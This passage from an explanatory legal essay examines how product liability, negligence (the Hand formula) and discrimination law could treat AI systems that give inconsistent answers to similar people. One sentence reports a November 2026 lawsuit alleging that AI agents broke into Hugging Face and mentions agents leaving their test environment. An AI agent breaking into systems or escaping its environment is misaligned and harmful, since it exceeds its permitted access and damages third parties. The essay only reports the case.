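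Her claim may succeed even though the app usually works. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a case about pacemakers under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a device could count as defective if it belonged to a group with a potential defect, without proof of a fault in that particular device. The court was already reasoning about a distribution of devices, but applying that reasoning to the possible answers of one program would be a new step.

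The directive makes the patient's proof easier in several ways:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.
- If the developer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused her injury.
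- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely.

The developer can rebut each presumption, but reruns could give the patient much of the evidence she needs. Her apologetic wording was necessary for at least (0.30 − 0.05) / 0.30 = 83% of such wrong answers, which would be good evidence that a causal link is likely. For more evidence, she would want the logs and the developer's own tests. The disclosure rule covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so it may not help if the company deleted its logs lawfully. The directive also doesn't specify whether disclosure includes access to a withdrawn model for new runs.

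Under these rules, a manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It can't do so if the defect came from software or updates within its control, so a developer can still be liable when an unannounced update makes its app more sensitive to tone. The developer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, and it owes that person the same amount even if a deployer contributed to the harm.

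The developer can still argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The standard is objective, so a developer that never considered tone can't plead ignorance when published studies describe the effect. It is harder to judge whether a rare fault could have been discovered. At Jev's price, three million test runs would cost about $390 and would probably reveal a random one-in-a-million failure, but they might never reveal one that only a strange phrase triggers.

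### Negligence and the price of a precaution

In common-law countries, the applicant could try to sue the bank for negligence. Her first obstacle would be that courts are often reluctant to recognise a duty of care for purely financial losses, which has little to do with the system's randomness. If a court did recognise a duty, it would ask whether the bank should have foreseen this kind of harm and whether it took reasonable precautions. She would not have to show that the bank should have foreseen her particular refusal.

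The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test for precautions in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability of harm P times the loss L:

B < P × L

If a bank wrongly refuses 1% of 10,000 qualified applicants a year and each refusal costs $2,000, the expected loss is $200,000 a year. Asking the model about every application six times, with the facts in different orders, would cost about $7.80 a year at Jev's price. Staff time for testing would cost far more, but a $20,000 project would still be worthwhile if it prevented more than ten wrongful refusals a year.

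Human review is a closer case. If the bank paid underwriters $60,000 a year to check refusals and they caught half of the wrongful ones, they would prevent $100,000 in losses. If they caught only a quarter, they would prevent $50,000, and the bank would not be negligent under this test for skipping the review. Whether a bank is negligent therefore depends on how many errors a precaution would prevent, which the bank can't know without measuring its system.

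Hand's formula is a guide, and courts don't usually calculate with it. It also covers only losses that someone has put a price on, and it is hard to put a price on a patient's death or the insult of an arbitrary decision.

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can argue that others share the fault. A bank could argue, for example, that nobody could have foreseen this type of error. Whether it had rerun cases through the model, and what the reruns showed, would then be central evidence.

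### Whose knowledge counts?

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal decided whose knowledge counted when programs had acted without anyone watching. B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from market prices, and B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

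Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the traders on the other side had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 knew it. But no one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The programs were deterministic, so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the extreme price as a safeguard in case market data failed. The majority found that he had not meant to exploit anyone's mistake, and Quoine lost.

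This approach works when a programmer's instructions fix what the program will do in each situation. Nobody wrote an instruction that made the bank's model refuse the applicant, so nobody's thoughts at the time of programming correspond to her refusal. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop as disputes arose, especially over computers that could be said to have a mind of their own. Courts could extend the approach modestly by asking what the developer and the bank knew about the range of answers the model was likely to give. A developer that had measured the 44-point gap knew something specific about the applicant's risk, even if it didn't know who she was.

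A pending case may test how courts treat foreseeability when nobody programmed a system's individual acts. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case does not concern inconsistent decisions about similar people, but the two sides may have to argue about how precisely a developer must foresee an event. An event is easier to foresee when it is described in general terms, such as "agents may leave their test environment".

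### A duty to look for a steadier system?

One could argue that the bank is at fault if it doesn't use an equally accurate system that is much less sensitive to the order of the facts. US discrimination law has a similar argument. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) starts from model multiplicity, the fact that equally accurate models can differ in other ways, including the share of each group they approve. A lender whose model approves fewer Black applicants can therefore almost always find another that is as accurate and less discriminatory.

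Black and colleagues build on a legal rule with three steps. The claimant shows that a practice disadvantages a protected group, the company shows that the practice serves a legitimate need, and the claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the same need with less harm. Black and colleagues argue that a model is hardly "necessary" if the company could have found an equally good and fairer one with reasonable effort. They would require the company to show at the second step that it searched for one, because it has the data and already compares many models to find the most accurate.

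The idea has some support in older cases, which held that an employer must show there was no acceptable alternative with less racial impact. Later decisions put more of the burden on claimants. In 1991, Congress tried to settle part of the dispute by restoring the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before a Supreme Court decision that Congress disliked. Black and colleagues point out that the law was already unclear on that date. Their proposal was never settled law, and an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give enforcement of such rules low priority, so the proposal is more useful here as an argument than as a guide to current enforcement.

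The argument also applies well to unstable systems. It is hard to call a bank's template necessary if an equally accurate one would treat applicants with identical finances alike. The bank is also far better placed than the applicant to look for such a template.

One objection is cost, since a search takes staff time and a steadier system may run more slowly. Black and colleagues answer a similar objection by asking only for reasonable steps. They say companies should at least make changes that pay for themselves and follow methods that research has shown to work, and should spend more when the harm is greater. By that standard, a large bank has little excuse for not testing its template, while a small lender might reasonably rely on its supplier's tests.

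**The standard is unclear.** Two systems are rarely equally accurate, so someone must decide how much difference to ignore. One attempt to find a fairer lending model ended in disagreement over this question. The lender Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its system. The monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants, then tried every combination of the model's input features and adjusted its training settings. It found several less discriminatory models whose performance was within the range of uncertainty for the original model. Upstart replied that the alternative would make its predictions unacceptably less accurate, and declined to adopt the monitor's approach. The process took most of two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

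A search for a steadier system would face the same dispute, and another about what "steadier" means. Setting the temperature to 0 can make repeated requests give the same answer, but the order of the options can still affect that answer. A workable duty would therefore have to cover changes in incidental inputs as well as repeated requests, and specify which inputs to test. In the comparison of remedies for option order, one trained model removed the effect completely but was half a point less accurate than the ordinary model. A court would need a rule for deciding whether that counts as equal.

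Product liability law also limits the argument, because under the European Union's directive a product is not defective just because a better one exists. The patient could use a more consistent app as evidence of what is achievable, but she would still have to show that hers fell below the safety she was entitled to expect. The comparison matters more in a negligence claim, because a cheap alternative bears directly on whether the defendant took reasonable care.

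The law already treats unjustified disparities between groups as a wrong, which is the most important difference between discrimination and arbitrariness. Ganesh and colleagues, in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, note a lack of legal arguments against arbitrariness itself. They propose using Canadian discrimination law to address some of it, by treating greater arbitrariness for a protected group as an adverse impact.

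Suppose a bank approves 60% of both native-born and immigrant applicants, but reordering the facts changes 5% of decisions for the first group and 15% for the second. An audit of approval rates would find nothing wrong, although immigrants' results depend on the order of the facts three times as often. Under the Canadian argument, an immigrant could complain about that difference. A native-born applicant with the same finances and the same unstable decision could not use this argument and would need another basis for her claim.
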